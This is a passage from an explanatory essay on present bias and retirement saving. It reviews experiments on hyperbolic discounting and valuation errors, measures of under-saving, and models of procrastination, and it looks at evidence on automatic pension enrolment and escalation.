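To test the idea, the researchers gave 500 online subjects two sets of 18 tasks. One set used ordinary choice lists, with hypothetical payments of $40 to $52 after delays of up to seven years. In the other, which they call an "atemporal mirror", subjects valued sums such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step removed 4% of what was left. Any winnings were paid immediately, so these tasks involved no waiting. Each had a right answer, in this example 50 × 0.96¹² or about $30.60, and subjects who gave a different one stood to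 lose money. After 84 steps, the counterpart of seven years, the $50 is worth only $1.62.

Subjects undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. If $100 shrinks by 4% at each step, for example, it is worth $96 after one step and about $3 after 84. Someone who valued it at $85 after one step and $30 after 84 would be implying a loss of 15% per step in the first case and 1.4% per step in the second. An economist who mistook the steps for months would call her a hyperbolic discounter.

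In the choices with real delays, the implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, 86% as much. (The coefficients in the paper's appendix give 89%.) Fitting the β-δ formula to the mirror answers produced a δ of 0.96, which is correct, and a β of 0.85. Most economists would read that β as clear present bias, although the mirrors involved no delays.

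Subjects who valued the mirrors highly also tended to value the matching delayed payments highly. The correlation was 0.34 after controlling for the length of the delay, which is high for this field.

In a separate experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 subjects, after each list, how likely it was that their true valuation lay in the range their choices implied. Subjects expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and they gave a different answer 60% of the time when they saw the same list twice. As the delay rose from one month to seven years, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions and by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. In decisions that were both confident and consistent, the decline was a tenth as strong as in the rest. The researchers conclude that valuation errors account for at least 90% of the decline.

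That 90% comes from comparing different decisions, often by different people, and those who feel sure of their answers may also have steadier preferences. The mirror result avoids this problem, but it depends on people making the same errors about months as about shrinking steps. A further experiment changed the difficulty directly. The researchers wrote $40 as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", or disguised the dates similarly, and allowed 25 seconds per list. Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and the choices became more hyperbolic. The link between doubt and hyperbolic choices also appeared when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year. It is hard to think of a preference about time that would explain all of these results, so a large role for error seems well supported, even if 90% is too precise.

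### What survives

In the 2025 journal version, Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes would make people's choices look hyperbolic even if they discounted at a constant rate. This undercuts much of the evidence from curve-fitting. If people's choices follow nearly the same curve when no time is involved, the hyperbola's better fit to choices about money is weak evidence of how they feel about waiting. So Enke and colleagues think policy should aim to reduce these errors and need not accommodate them as preferences.

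Experiments with a front-end delay are much less exposed to people's tendency to respond too little to the length of the gap between the two dates, because the gap stays fixed and the tendency affects both answers alike. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, the implied yearly discount rate fell by three to four percentage points. The corresponding change in the mirrors had the opposite effect, and the fall was unrelated to how unsure people felt. This looks like real but small present bias. If the yearly rate falls from 44% to 40%, β is only about 0.97 or 0.98. Ainslie's reversals between $50 and $100 also involve a fixed gap, of two years, so errors in responding to its length do not easily explain them.

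The chores experiment holds up for the same reason, since subjects divided the work between the same two dates each time. However, Enke and colleagues warn that choices about work or food require as much mental combining as choices about money and may suffer from similar mistakes. They think finding out will require new kinds of experiments. They also cite studies in which noise or confusion produced apparent demand for commitment, so the link in the Berkeley data between choosing commitment and having postponed work earlier is better evidence than the 59% take-up.

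### Replies and newer experiments

Critics have since questioned how much a person's doubt about her own answer can prove. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a reply from the researchers' side, accepts that they should have said more clearly that their conclusions were meant for cases where several independent methods agree. It stands by the result on discounting, which rests on the combined evidence from doubt, inconsistent answers, mirrors and added difficulty.

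Mirrors are disputed more sharply in research on risk, where Ryan Oprea, a co-author of *Complexity and Time*, had used them earlier. He found that people make much the same errors with mirrors of lotteries as prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, describes for real lotteries. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, objects that the subjects most likely to have understood the instructions, such as students and people who scored well on a reasoning test, followed the theory more closely for lotteries than for mirrors. If so, some of the errors in mirrors come from confusion about an unfamiliar task. Oprea replies that his finding still holds on average in the critics' chosen subsample and that they overestimate the confusion. This dispute does not settle anything about delay, but the same objection could apply there. If confusion inflated the errors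 in the mirrors of delay, the 86% would be too high.

Newer work on effort has found more present bias than the Berkeley study did. Cerrone et al. (2026) ran a three-day online experiment, which 115 people completed, and paid everyone on the third day. Subjects chose how much to work at various wages, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one. Because the date of the work and the wait for payment varied separately, the researchers could estimate β for both effort and money. Subjects took on 14% more tasks for a later day than for the same day. The estimates of β were between 0.70 and 0.79 for effort and between 0.95 and 1.09 for money, depending on the specification.

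Reddinger (2025) suspects that the usual laboratory procedure understates present bias. Experimenters typically ask many questions and carry out one answer at random, so any one answer is unlikely to count. In the Berkeley experiment, each decision made on the day had a 9% chance of counting. Reddinger asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and included a decision whose consequence was immediate and certain. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. If other researchers confirm this, many existing estimates for effort are too close to 1, the value that indicates no present bias.

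### How much present bias, and for which goods

For money that arrives reliably, β is probably between 0.95 and 1. Choice lists give lower averages, but these are hard to trust because a task with no delay can produce a β of 0.85. For tedious work, 0.9 is a reasonable but rough central estimate. Selective reporting may have made the published estimates too low, while random payment and patient student volunteers may have made them too high. A true figure of 0.8 would not be surprising. There is little evidence for food and health. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of reward types included two estimates for food and three for health, and only the health estimates differed reliably from those for money.

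Even a β of 0.9 can be enough to keep someone from filling in a pension form. Suppose the form takes effort c, each day's delay loses her a future benefit d, and she expects to do it tomorrow if she does not do it today. Ignoring δ, she waits whenever

d < c × (1 − β) / β

A person whose present-bias parameter, β, is 0.7 puts off a task if the loss from waiting a day is less than 43% of the effort the task takes. The threshold is 11% when β is 0.9 and 3% when it is 0.97. A single day without pension saving costs very little, so she may wait at any of these values.

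## Whether people save too little for retirement

Starting to save ten years late doesn't necessarily leave someone poor in old age, so any claim that people save too little needs a standard for what is enough. Economists can estimate what a household would have saved if it had planned well over its whole life. They can also set a share of past income that savings and pensions should replace, or ask older people whether they wish they had saved more. These methods give very different results for Americans. About 16% of households nearing retirement in 1992 had less than they would have saved with good lifetime planning, 39% of working-age households in 2022 were on track to fall short of an income target, and 59% of older people surveyed in 2016 wished they had saved more.

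### What a well-planned life requires

In a life-cycle model, a household spreads its spending over its lifetime to get the most utility from what it earns. Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, used such a model to set a savings target for each of 6,322 American households that were mostly in their fifties in 1992. The researchers had Social Security earnings records going back up to 41 years for about three quarters of the people in these households, and estimated earnings for the rest.

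Each household in the model chooses its spending to maximise the expected value of

Σ δᵗ · nₜ · u(cₜ / nₜ)

where cₜ is consumption in year t and nₜ is the size of the household, with a child counting for less than an adult. (Scholz and colleagues write the discount factor as β, but it is the ordinary yearly factor δ, and their model contains no present bias.) They set δ at 0.96 and the real return on savings at 4%. They also assumed that doubling a household's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to an eighth. The household doesn't know what it will earn, how long it will live or what its medical bills in retirement will be. It pays taxes, expects a state pension and has a basic safety net, but cannot borrow against future wages.

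The researchers solved this problem backwards, starting at age 100, the last possible year, when a household should spend everything it has. They then found the best choice at 99 for every level of wealth and medical costs, then at 98, and so on back to the first year of work. This gave them a rule for how much to save at each age. They applied the rule to each household's actual earnings year by year, starting from no wealth, to calculate how much wealth it should have had by 1992.

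Only 15.6% of households had less wealth than their target, and half of those were short by no more than $5,260 in 1992 dollars. The median target was $63,116, on top of the state pension and any pension promised by an employer, while the median household had $102,600. The model also accounted for 86% of the variation in wealth between households, compared with 15.5% for a model in which every household saves the same fraction of its income. The 86% drops to 45% if the model doesn't give each household its own expected level of earnings.

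The finding depends on whether people would use their home equity to fund retirement. Scholz and colleagues counted all of it as available. When they counted only half, 39% of households fell short of their savings targets. They also warn against applying the result to younger people, who may get less from the state. If Social Security had paid their own sample 25% less, 37% would have missed their targets.

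### Whether an assumed discount rate can reveal a mistake

Scholz and colleagues took δ from the range other economists had used, because estimating it from their data would have required too much computing. A more patient household should save more, so a higher δ raises the targets and the number of households that miss them. The middle column below shows what each value implies in a simple case with a 4% return and no risk, where a household's best plan is to multiply its consumption every year by (1.04 × δ)^(1/3).

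| Assumed δ | Best level of consumption 30 years later | Households below target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 28% lower | 11.9% |
| 0.96 | 2% lower | 15.6% |
| 1.00 | 48% higher | 21.1% |

If the discount factor δ is 0.93, a couple whose living standard drops by more than a quarter between ages 45 and 75 may be saving the optimal amount. Almost any low level of saving looks sensible if an economist assumes enough impatience. Economists can therefore use this method to test whether people save as competent planners with a given degree of patience would, but not whether people have that degree of patience.

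Present bias can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose a woman lives off her wealth with no fixed end date, and the value she gets from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she already spends. If she discounts at a constant rate, she should spend a share 1 − δ of her wealth each year. If she is present-biased, she will spend

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + βδ)

With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.97, she spends 4.2% of her wealth each year instead of 3%. After 30 years she has about a third less than if she had followed her own long-run weights. But someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.958 would also spend 4.2%. An economist who saw only her wealth and assumed a δ of 0.96 would conclude she was saving almost perfectly. The close fit that Scholz and colleagues found doesn't rule out present bias, since a bias that most people share would look like a slightly lower δ.

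They themselves concede that people might be preparing badly and the model might be poor, with the two errors cancelling out. They also could not explain why so many households had more than their targets. Some of these households probably wanted to leave money to their children, since those who expected to leave $100,000 or more tended to have larger surpluses.

### Targets based on past income

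Most public warnings about under-saving are based on a replacement rate, which is retirement income as a share of income before retirement. The target is usually below 100%, because retired people pay less tax, no longer need to save and have often paid off their mortgages. In the United States, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College publishes the National Retirement Risk Index, the percentage of working-age households whose projected retirement income is more than 10% below their target. A household earning $60,000 with a target of 75% would need $45,000 a year, and the researchers would count it as "at risk" if they projected less than $40,500.

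The latest edition of *The National Retirement Risk Index* (Yin, Chen and Munnell, 2024) put 39% of households at risk in 2022, down from 47% in 2019 and the lowest figure since the index began in 2004. Very little of the improvement came from people deciding to save more for old age. A 22% rise in house prices after inflation accounted for 5.1 of the 8 percentage points. Another 1.6 points came from extra saving during the pandemic, when the government was sending out stimulus money.

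House prices matter this much because the researchers assume retired people will take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the home they don't have to repay while living there, and turn the proceeds and all their other savings into a guaranteed income for life. Few people do this, so Yin and colleagues call their 39% a lower bound. They cite researchers at the investment company Vanguard who left housing out and found that at least 70% of households would fall short. Vanguard more recently estimated that 42% of Americans are on track to keep up their lifestyle, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard finds retirement readiness improving, but gaps remain for many Americans* (2025).

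Revell (2026), in *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*, reports that the median retirement account grew by 11% between 2022 and 2025, to $106,000, and that 54.9% of families now have such an account. These figures come from the Federal Reserve survey on which the index is based. But the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) also describes a growing group of families that appear to be under financial stress, so these gains may not have reached the households most likely to fall short.

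Britain's Pensions Commission, which the government set up in July 2025, published its interim report in May 2026. According to the accompanying press release, *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*, 15 million people are under-saving, and the number could reach 19 million if nothing changes. About 18 million people, or 45% of working-age adults, are not saving into a pension, although nearly half of them have jobs. The press release does not give how much income the Commission counts as enough, so readers cannot compare its 15 million directly with the American 39%.

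The two British totals also show that not saving is different from under-saving, since more people save nothing than under-save. If both counts cover the same population, at least three million people who currently pay nothing into a pension must be on course for an adequate income. Some may have built up a pension in an earlier job, and others may need little beyond what the state will pay them.

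### What older people wish they had done

Asking people about their own saving avoids assuming a discount rate for them. *Saving Regret* (Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79. It asked whether they would save more, less or about the same if they could redo their spending and saving since they were around 45.

People can wish they had saved more without considering what they would have given up, so the researchers tried to make the trade-off explicit. Half the respondents saw the option "save more", and 66.6% of them chose it. The other half saw "spend less and save more", which 60.9% chose. Everyone who wished they had saved more then had to either name what they would have cut, such as cars, clothes or holidays, or say that they could not have cut anything. After that, 58.5% of the whole sample still wished they had saved more, and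 1.7% wished they had saved less.

People's answers match their circumstances fairly closely. Among the poorest quarter by wealth, 71.9% had regrets, compared with 38.9% of the richest. But 38.9% is high for a group that is mostly comfortable, which suggests that counting people with regrets overstates how many saved too little. People can also wish they had saved more and still think they have enough. PLANSPONSOR's *Retirement Confidence Among Workers, Retirees Slips to Lowest Point* (2026) reports that 73% of American retirees in a 2026 survey were very or somewhat confident that they had enough money.

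Regret also reflects luck. Suppose one worker in ten permanently loses her job at 55, and everybody saves a sensible amount against that risk. Those who lose their jobs will wish they had saved more, although their plan was as good as anyone's. A strictly rational person would not regret a decision that was right given what she knew, but Börsch-Supan and colleagues doubt that many people think this way. The other nine workers saved more than they turned out to need. Since hardly anyone in the survey wished they had saved less, people seem to notice a shortfall much more readily than a surplus.

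### Why the figures differ

| Standard | Whom it covers | Share falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Best lifetime plan with δ at 0.96, counting all housing wealth | US households mostly in their fifties, 1992 | 15.6% |
| The same plan, counting half of housing wealth | The same households | 39% |
| Same living standard after retirement as before, counting housing wealth | US households aged 30 to 59, 2022 | 39% |
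| Own wish to have saved more | Americans aged 60 to 79, 2016 | 58.5% |

The risk index counts only shortfalls of more than 10%, while Scholz and colleagues counted any shortfall, so leniency about small shortfalls does not explain the gap between the first row and the third.

More of the difference comes from the savings target each group of researchers uses. The risk index assumes that a household wants the same consumption after retirement as before it. In the life-cycle model, a couple with three children should spend heavily while the children are at home and can live on less once they have left, so the couple needs less retirement savings. Consumption in the model can also fall late in life, when people are less likely to be alive to enjoy it.

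The people studied also differ. Scholz and colleagues looked at households close to retirement, whose wealth they could observe, and many of these households had employer pensions that promised an income. The index includes people as young as 30, so the researchers have to project their future savings from the saving patterns of earlier generations. More of these people depend on individual accounts, which require contributions to grow.

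Most Americans who were close to retirement in 1992 seem to have prepared adequately, at least if they were willing to draw on their home equity. Under-saving seems more common among people working today, but it is heavily concentrated in certain groups. By the risk index, 72% of renters are at risk, compared with 24% of homeowners. The share is 13% for households with a promised pension, 35% for those with only an individual account, and 64% for those with neither. A bias that affected everyone equally would not produce these differences.

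### Present bias and errors about compounding

Exponential-growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when growth compounds. The worker from earlier, who saves 2,400 a year at 5% for 40 years, ends up with about 290,000. If she forgets that interest earns interest, she will expect about 190,000. She will also think that starting ten years late reduces her final savings by 34%, when it reduces them by 45%.

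This error could make people save less or more. Someone who thinks her money will grow slowly may see little point in saving. But if she is determined to reach 290,000, she will believe she needs to put aside 3,670 a year and will save too much. Only data can show which reaction is more common.

*The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, by Gopi Shah Goda and her co-authors, measured present bias, the long-run discount factor and exponential-growth bias in a broad sample of Americans and compared the results with their retirement savings. All three predicted savings, even among people with similar IQ, financial knowledge and personal circumstances. Present bias and exponential-growth bias were common but separate traits. People who did not realise they had these biases had saved even less, which fits the idea that a naive person keeps expecting to start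 next month.

If these relationships are causal, removing both biases would raise retirement savings by 12%, or by as much as 70% after a correction for measurement error. Correcting is reasonable in principle because a noisy measure of β makes any link with savings look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the measured trait is noise, the estimated effect will be about half the true one. But a correction that raises the estimate almost sixfold depends heavily on assumptions about the noise. The standard assumption is that the errors are unrelated to anything else that affects saving, and Enke and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt it. People who find valuation tasks confusing can appear present-biased, and may also find pension plans confusing. The controls for IQ and financial knowledge reduce this problem but probably don't eliminate it.

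A 12% increase in saving would do little to reduce the national share of households at risk. Someone who pays 6% of her wages into a pension would pay 6.7% instead. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Would More Saving Affect the National Retirement Risk Index?* considers a much larger change, in which eligible workers pay in an extra 5% of their wages. Even that only modestly reduced the share at risk from an older figure of 50%. Combining more saving with two extra years of work reduced it to about 25%. A 70% increase in saving would matter much more, so the importance of these biases depends on the size of the increase, which nobody has established.

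### Caring about one's older self

Some people may save little because the person they will be at 75 feels like a stranger. The psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues tested this idea in experiments published in 2011. In one, volunteers looked into a virtual-reality mirror and saw themselves either as they were or digitally aged. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who saw their aged selves put about twice as much into retirement as those who saw their current selves.

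Participants in the earlier experiment allocated imaginary money soon after a striking experience, so on its own it is weak evidence about how people save over a lifetime. In a later field experiment, Hershfield and other researchers gave savers in Mexico access to aged pictures of themselves and found that more of them made pension contributions. Real deposits are better evidence, but a single extra payment doesn't show that people would keep contributing for 40 years.

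It's also unclear why the pictures work. They may lead people to give old age more weight, which is Hershfield's explanation. But a picture sent with an invitation to contribute is also a reminder, which could help people who already cared about their old age but kept forgetting to save.

### Bad luck, low pay and state pensions

The survey on regret included a direct comparison between procrastination and bad luck. Respondents rated themselves on statements about putting off difficult tasks, giving up early and living for today. They also listed events that had left their finances better or worse than they expected. Regret was only loosely related to the statements about procrastination. It was closely related to the events:

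- Among people with bad surprises and no good ones, 73.4% wished they had saved more.
- Among those with only good surprises, 36.2% did.
- The figure was 79.4% for people whose health had limited their work, and 77.3% for those who had been hit by unemployment.

Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2023) again report only weak evidence of a link between saving regret and procrastination in the journal version, *Saving regret and procrastination*. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026) extended the comparison to a second country in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*. About half of their respondents aged 60 to 74 had regrets about their saving. The share was larger in the United States, where people had experienced more economic shocks. Singapore requires people to save for retirement, housing and health care, which seems to reduce the long-term damage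 from such shocks.

The evidence that shocks matter is strong, but the evidence that procrastination doesn't matter is weaker because the survey measured procrastination crudely. When asked how often they put off things they should do, 77% of the American respondents chose "some time", so the question barely distinguishes between respondents. People with regrets may also remember their misfortunes better than their own delays. Luck alone doesn't easily explain why 81% of people with very low financial literacy had regrets, compared with 44.6% of those with high or very high literacy, or why regret was more common among people who planned only a few months ahead.

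Low pay accounts for much of the shortfall that income targets measure. In the risk index, 65% of low-income households are at risk, compared with 23% of high-income ones. Yin, Chen and Munnell (2023) point out in an earlier edition, *The National Retirement Risk Index*, that being at risk means different things for the two groups. A high-income household may have to give up some comforts, while a low-income one may struggle to afford necessities. The low-income household may already have been struggling at 40, in which case saving more would have moved the hardship earlier. A pay rise can even push a household into the at-risk group, because it raises the living standard that retirement income has to match.

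State pensions give many low earners a good reason to save little. Scholz and colleagues calculated a median savings target of just $2,050 for the tenth of households with the lowest lifetime earnings. The target was low partly because Social Security replaces a larger share of low wages than of high ones, and partly because these families had raised more children. Means-tested benefits also weaken the case for saving. If the state tops up every pensioner's income to 9,000 a year, a worker who expects a pension of 8,000 gains no retirement income by saving enough to add 1,000 a year, because she loses the same amount in top-up.

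Even so, 30.4% of that lowest-earning tenth missed their targets, against 5.4% of the highest-earning tenth. Once Scholz and colleagues allowed for marriage and other characteristics, lifetime earnings had no statistically significant effect on whether a household fell short. Married households were 22 percentage points less likely to fall short than single ones, and single people tend to earn less.

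Unstable work also reduces retirement saving, because someone whose income may stop next month needs money she can reach, and a pension locks it away for decades. In Britain, only 4% of people who work entirely for themselves are saving for retirement, while 89% of eligible employees save into a workplace pension, up from 55% in 2012, before automatic enrolment had spread. Irregular earnings probably explain some of the gap. But the self-employed also have no employer to enrol them or add contributions, so their low rate of saving doesn't prove that they care less about old age.

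## Why people put off enrolling in pensions, and what automatic enrolment changes

Some employers enrol new staff in the pension plan unless they opt out, while others wait for them to fill in a form. This difference has a large effect on who joins, but a much smaller one on how much people have saved several jobs later. It should hardly matter to someone who discounts at a constant rate, because she would join at once if she wanted the pension and opt out at once if she didn't.

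### One form, put off every day

Suppose a worker wants the pension. The form takes 50 units of effort on the day she fills it in, and each day without a pension leaves her 10 units worse off in old age. Her β is 0.7 and her δ is 1, so she gives anything that happens after today 70% of its full value.

| When she enrols | Total cost | Cost as she sees it today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 60 | 0.7 × 60 = 42 |
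| In two days | 70 | 0.7 × 70 = 49 |
| In three days | 80 | 0.7 × 80 = 56 |

Enrolling tomorrow looks best to her, so she waits. The next day she compares the same four numbers and waits again. If she is naive, she expects each time to enrol the following day. After 100 days she has lost 1,000 units to avoid a 50-unit chore, although she would never have agreed to a delay of 100 days, or even of three.

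With a β of 0.7, she waits as long as a day's delay costs less than 43% of the effort of enrolling, or about 21.4 units here. She would still wait if the daily cost doubled from 10 to 20 units, because enrolling tomorrow would feel like 49 units, compared with 50 for enrolling today.

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with a deadline. Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. Without present bias, she writes the report on the first Saturday. If she is naive and has a β of 0.5, she compares missing a film worth 3 today with half of 5 next week, so she goes to the cinema. She does the same on the next two Saturdays, comparing 5 with half of 8 and then 8 with half of 13. She then has to write the report on the last Saturday and miss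 the film she most wanted to see.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the effort comes before the benefit, these small losses can add up until a naive person with even a slight present bias suffers the largest loss the model allows. With a β of 0.95, for example, the worker with the pension form keeps waiting as long as each day's delay loses her less than about 2.6 units. If she loses 2 units a day, she keeps putting it off and has lost 200 units after 100 days.

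Having more options can make people more likely to delay. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a woman has $10,000 for her retirement in 30 years, in an account that pays 1%. Left there, it will grow to about $13,500. In an account paying 6%, it would grow to about $57,400, and if that were the only alternative she might move the money straight away. But she believes that with some effort she could find an account paying 6.2%, which would add about $3,300 more. She plans to look for it soon, keeps putting off the search, and leaves the money at 1%.

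### What changes if she knows herself

A sophisticated worker has the same β of 0.7, but she works out what she will really do tomorrow instead of assuming that she will enrol because she would like to. Suppose she knows that she would enrol on Thursday if she hadn't already. On Wednesday she would rather wait one day, and on Tuesday she would rather wait two, since a two-day delay looks like 49 and enrolling at once looks like 50. On Monday, waiting would mean a three-day delay, which looks like 56, so she enrols that day. Whatever day she starts from, she puts the form off for two days at most.

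For the same reason, a sophisticated person writes her report on the second Saturday. She can see that if she waited, she would choose the film on the third Saturday and then miss the best one.

Most people probably fall somewhere in between, and O'Donoghue and Rabin also model a person who foresees her present bias but underestimates it. In the pension example, a tiny error is enough to stop the worker from ever enrolling. Suppose her β is 0.7 but she thinks it will be 0.72 from tomorrow. She then expects to refuse any further delay of two days, because 0.72 × 70 is 50.4, which is more than 50. She therefore believes that if she waits today, she will enrol tomorrow or the day after. Both delays are acceptable to her, so she waits, and she reasons the same way every day. An error this small does not always matter. For any given task, someone whose forecast is close enough to her true β will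 get it done, and in this example the forecast must be below about 0.714.

Self-knowledge helps less when the pleasure comes before the cost. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the same person has a coupon for only one of the four films. With a β of 0.5, a naive person means to wait for the film worth 13 but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the one worth 8. A sophisticated person knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so she would see no point in holding out on the second. Because she foresees this, she uses the coupon on the first Saturday and sees the film worth 3. A saver who expects to raid her pension in five years may similarly decide that she might as well spend the money now.

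### Paying to restrict oneself

A commitment device makes it harder or more expensive for a person to change her mind later. The sophisticated worker who is about to enrol on Monday, at a burden of 50 units, would prefer a binding promise to enrol on Tuesday, because on Monday that burden feels like only 42. She would give up to 8 units for the promise. A naive worker would give nothing, because she already expects to enrol on Tuesday. Demand for commitment devices is therefore evidence that people have present bias and foresee it, but a lack of demand is poor evidence that they don't have it.

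Some people want limits on access to their own savings. *Self-Control and Saving for Retirement* (Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman, 1998) reports that Americans saved for the holidays in about 10 million Christmas club accounts in 1995. Because these accounts pay little interest and restrict withdrawals, they are better evidence of a wish for restraint than houses or pensions. In a survey the paper cites, 60% of Americans wanted to keep the legal limits on early withdrawals from retirement plans and 36% wanted to loosen them. That is weaker evidence, since respondents gave up nothing by expressing an opinion and some may have been thinking of other people's self-control. When experimenters let people divide money between a freely available account and a locked one paying the same interest, people put the most into the locked account when its restrictions were strictest.

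The Berkeley experiment on tedious work suggests that people are much less willing to pay for restraint. A pension policy that relies on workers to seek out restrictions would probably miss most of those who need them, especially the naive ones.

### Stated plans and pension records

A direct way to look for postponement is to compare what people intend to do with what they later do. *Defined Contribution Pensions* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2002) compared a survey of employees at a large American company with records from their 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, in which each worker decides how much to pay in. According to a later review, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), 68% of the employees surveyed felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more in the near future,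 but only 3% did so.

Even if everyone who acted had planned to, only about one planner in eight followed through. Someone who gave old age little weight would have no reason to make such a plan, so the gap between planning and acting looks like postponement. But at least 44% of the employees thought they were saving too little and had no plan to change that soon, so postponement doesn't account for everyone. Some of them may have been short of money, and others may have said what they thought a responsible person should say.

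Larger surveys also find that people fall short of their own targets. In a 1993 survey used by Laibson and colleagues, Americans aged 29 to 47 said what share of their household income they should be saving for retirement and what share they were saving. The median gap was 10% of income, and only 4.7% of people were saving more than their target. If people were simply bad at judging how much to save, more of them should have been saving above their target. But people asked what they "should" save may name an ideal without thinking about what they would have to cut, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

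A worker who delays a decision may also have a good reason, such as needing time to compare the options. PLANSPONSOR's *Procrastinators Exhibit Suboptimal Retirement Savings Behavior* describes a study by Brown and Previtero, who used records of how often employees visited their plan's online enrolment tool to separate those who were using the time from those who were only putting off the choice. The procrastinators accounted for the differences in retirement preparation. Brown and Previtero conclude that only present bias can explain all their results. However, their evidence compares different people, and procrastinators may differ from their colleagues in other ways as well.

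### What happens when nobody fills in the form

Under automatic enrolment, a worker who never gets round to filling in a form ends up with a pension rather than without one. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had introduced it for new employees. Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 86% participated under automatic enrolment, compared with 37% without it. Nearly two thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment.

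Beshears and colleagues found similar effects at other large employers. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring and by 31 to 34 points after three years, by which time many of the employees who had to sign up themselves had done so. Employer contributions seem to matter less. When one employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching its workers' contributions, participation fell by only 8 points.

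Workers who do nothing also get the plan's default contribution rate. One company enrolled a first group of workers at 3% of pay and a later group at 6%. After 15 to 24 months, 24% of the first group were paying 6%, compared with 49% of the second. A low default can also leave some people saving less than they would have chosen for themselves.

People don't accept every default. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied an employer that set the default contribution rate at 12%, far above the usual 3% to 6%. Only a quarter of employees were still at that rate a year after they joined. Germany introduced automatic enrolment in its public pension for low-income employees. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that this raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most people opted out. The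 effect was larger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled, so part of it may come from workers who never made a decision.

Several experiments and changes of policy help explain why people stay where their employer puts them.

- **Deadlines.** One company had required new employees to state by a deadline how much they wanted to save, even if the answer was nothing. It then switched to an ordinary form with no deadline. Three months after hiring, participation was 28 percentage points higher among people who had faced the deadline. Without one, employees took two and a half years to reach the same level. Since the company did not choose for them in either case, many of the late joiners had probably wanted the pension all along.
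- **Simpler forms.** At two large employers, researchers gave people who had not joined a form with one box to tick, which enrolled them at a preset rate with preset investments. Participation among them rose by 10 to 20 points within three months. This fits both the saver who keeps meaning to look for 6.2% and a simpler account in which the choice is hard work.
- **Random assignment.** Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 points, as much as adding 50% to whatever people saved. From further experiments with the same employees, they attribute most of the effect to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

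The Afghan experiment is the best evidence that present bias contributes to the effect, because participants were enrolled at random. But it doesn't show how long the savings last.

### Pledging the next pay rise

Automatic enrolment usually starts at a low rate, and many workers stay there. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) tried to address this with Save More Tomorrow, a programme that asks employees to pledge part of their future pay rises to their pensions. The sacrifice starts later, and take-home pay never falls.

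Present bias can make someone who refuses to save more today agree to do it next year, like the town that votes for next year's flood wall. Suppose she pledges to save more when she gets a pay rise, giving up 100 units of utility then for a benefit of 120 in old age. When the rise arrives, a β of 0.7 makes the benefit worth only 84 to her, so she would gain 16 units by cancelling. But if cancelling takes more than 16 units of effort, she will leave the pledge in place.

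Employees who joined the programme saved more year after year, but they had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen to save. Employers later began to raise contributions automatically for everyone who did not object (automatic escalation). Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) reported that acceptance rose from about 25% to about 85% when employers made automatic escalation the default. For all but one of the plans, however, they could see only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due, not whether contributions then went up.

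### What is left after several jobs

Automatic enrolment was already widespread by the time researchers could follow workers for longer. Britain, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Lithuania and Turkey had adopted it nationally, and a 2022 American law requires most new 401(k) plans to use automatic enrolment and escalation. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?* that the long-run gains were much smaller than the early results had suggested.

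Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new staff, so they compared 62,430 people who started in the year after the change with 55,937 who started in the year before. Earlier studies had mostly looked at workers who stayed with their employer. This one included those who left, and counted only money that remained in retirement accounts. The result was expressed as the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same savings. For example, someone who pays in 6% of her wages and withdraws half the money when she leaves counts as saving roughly 3%.

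At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimated gain shrank with each step:

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as % of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| Also employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Also withdrawals | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because people who were not enrolled automatically gradually join or raise their contributions. The second occurs because many American employers take back some or all of their own contributions if a worker leaves within a few years. This affected many people, since between 43% and 90% of new staff at the nine firms left within five years.

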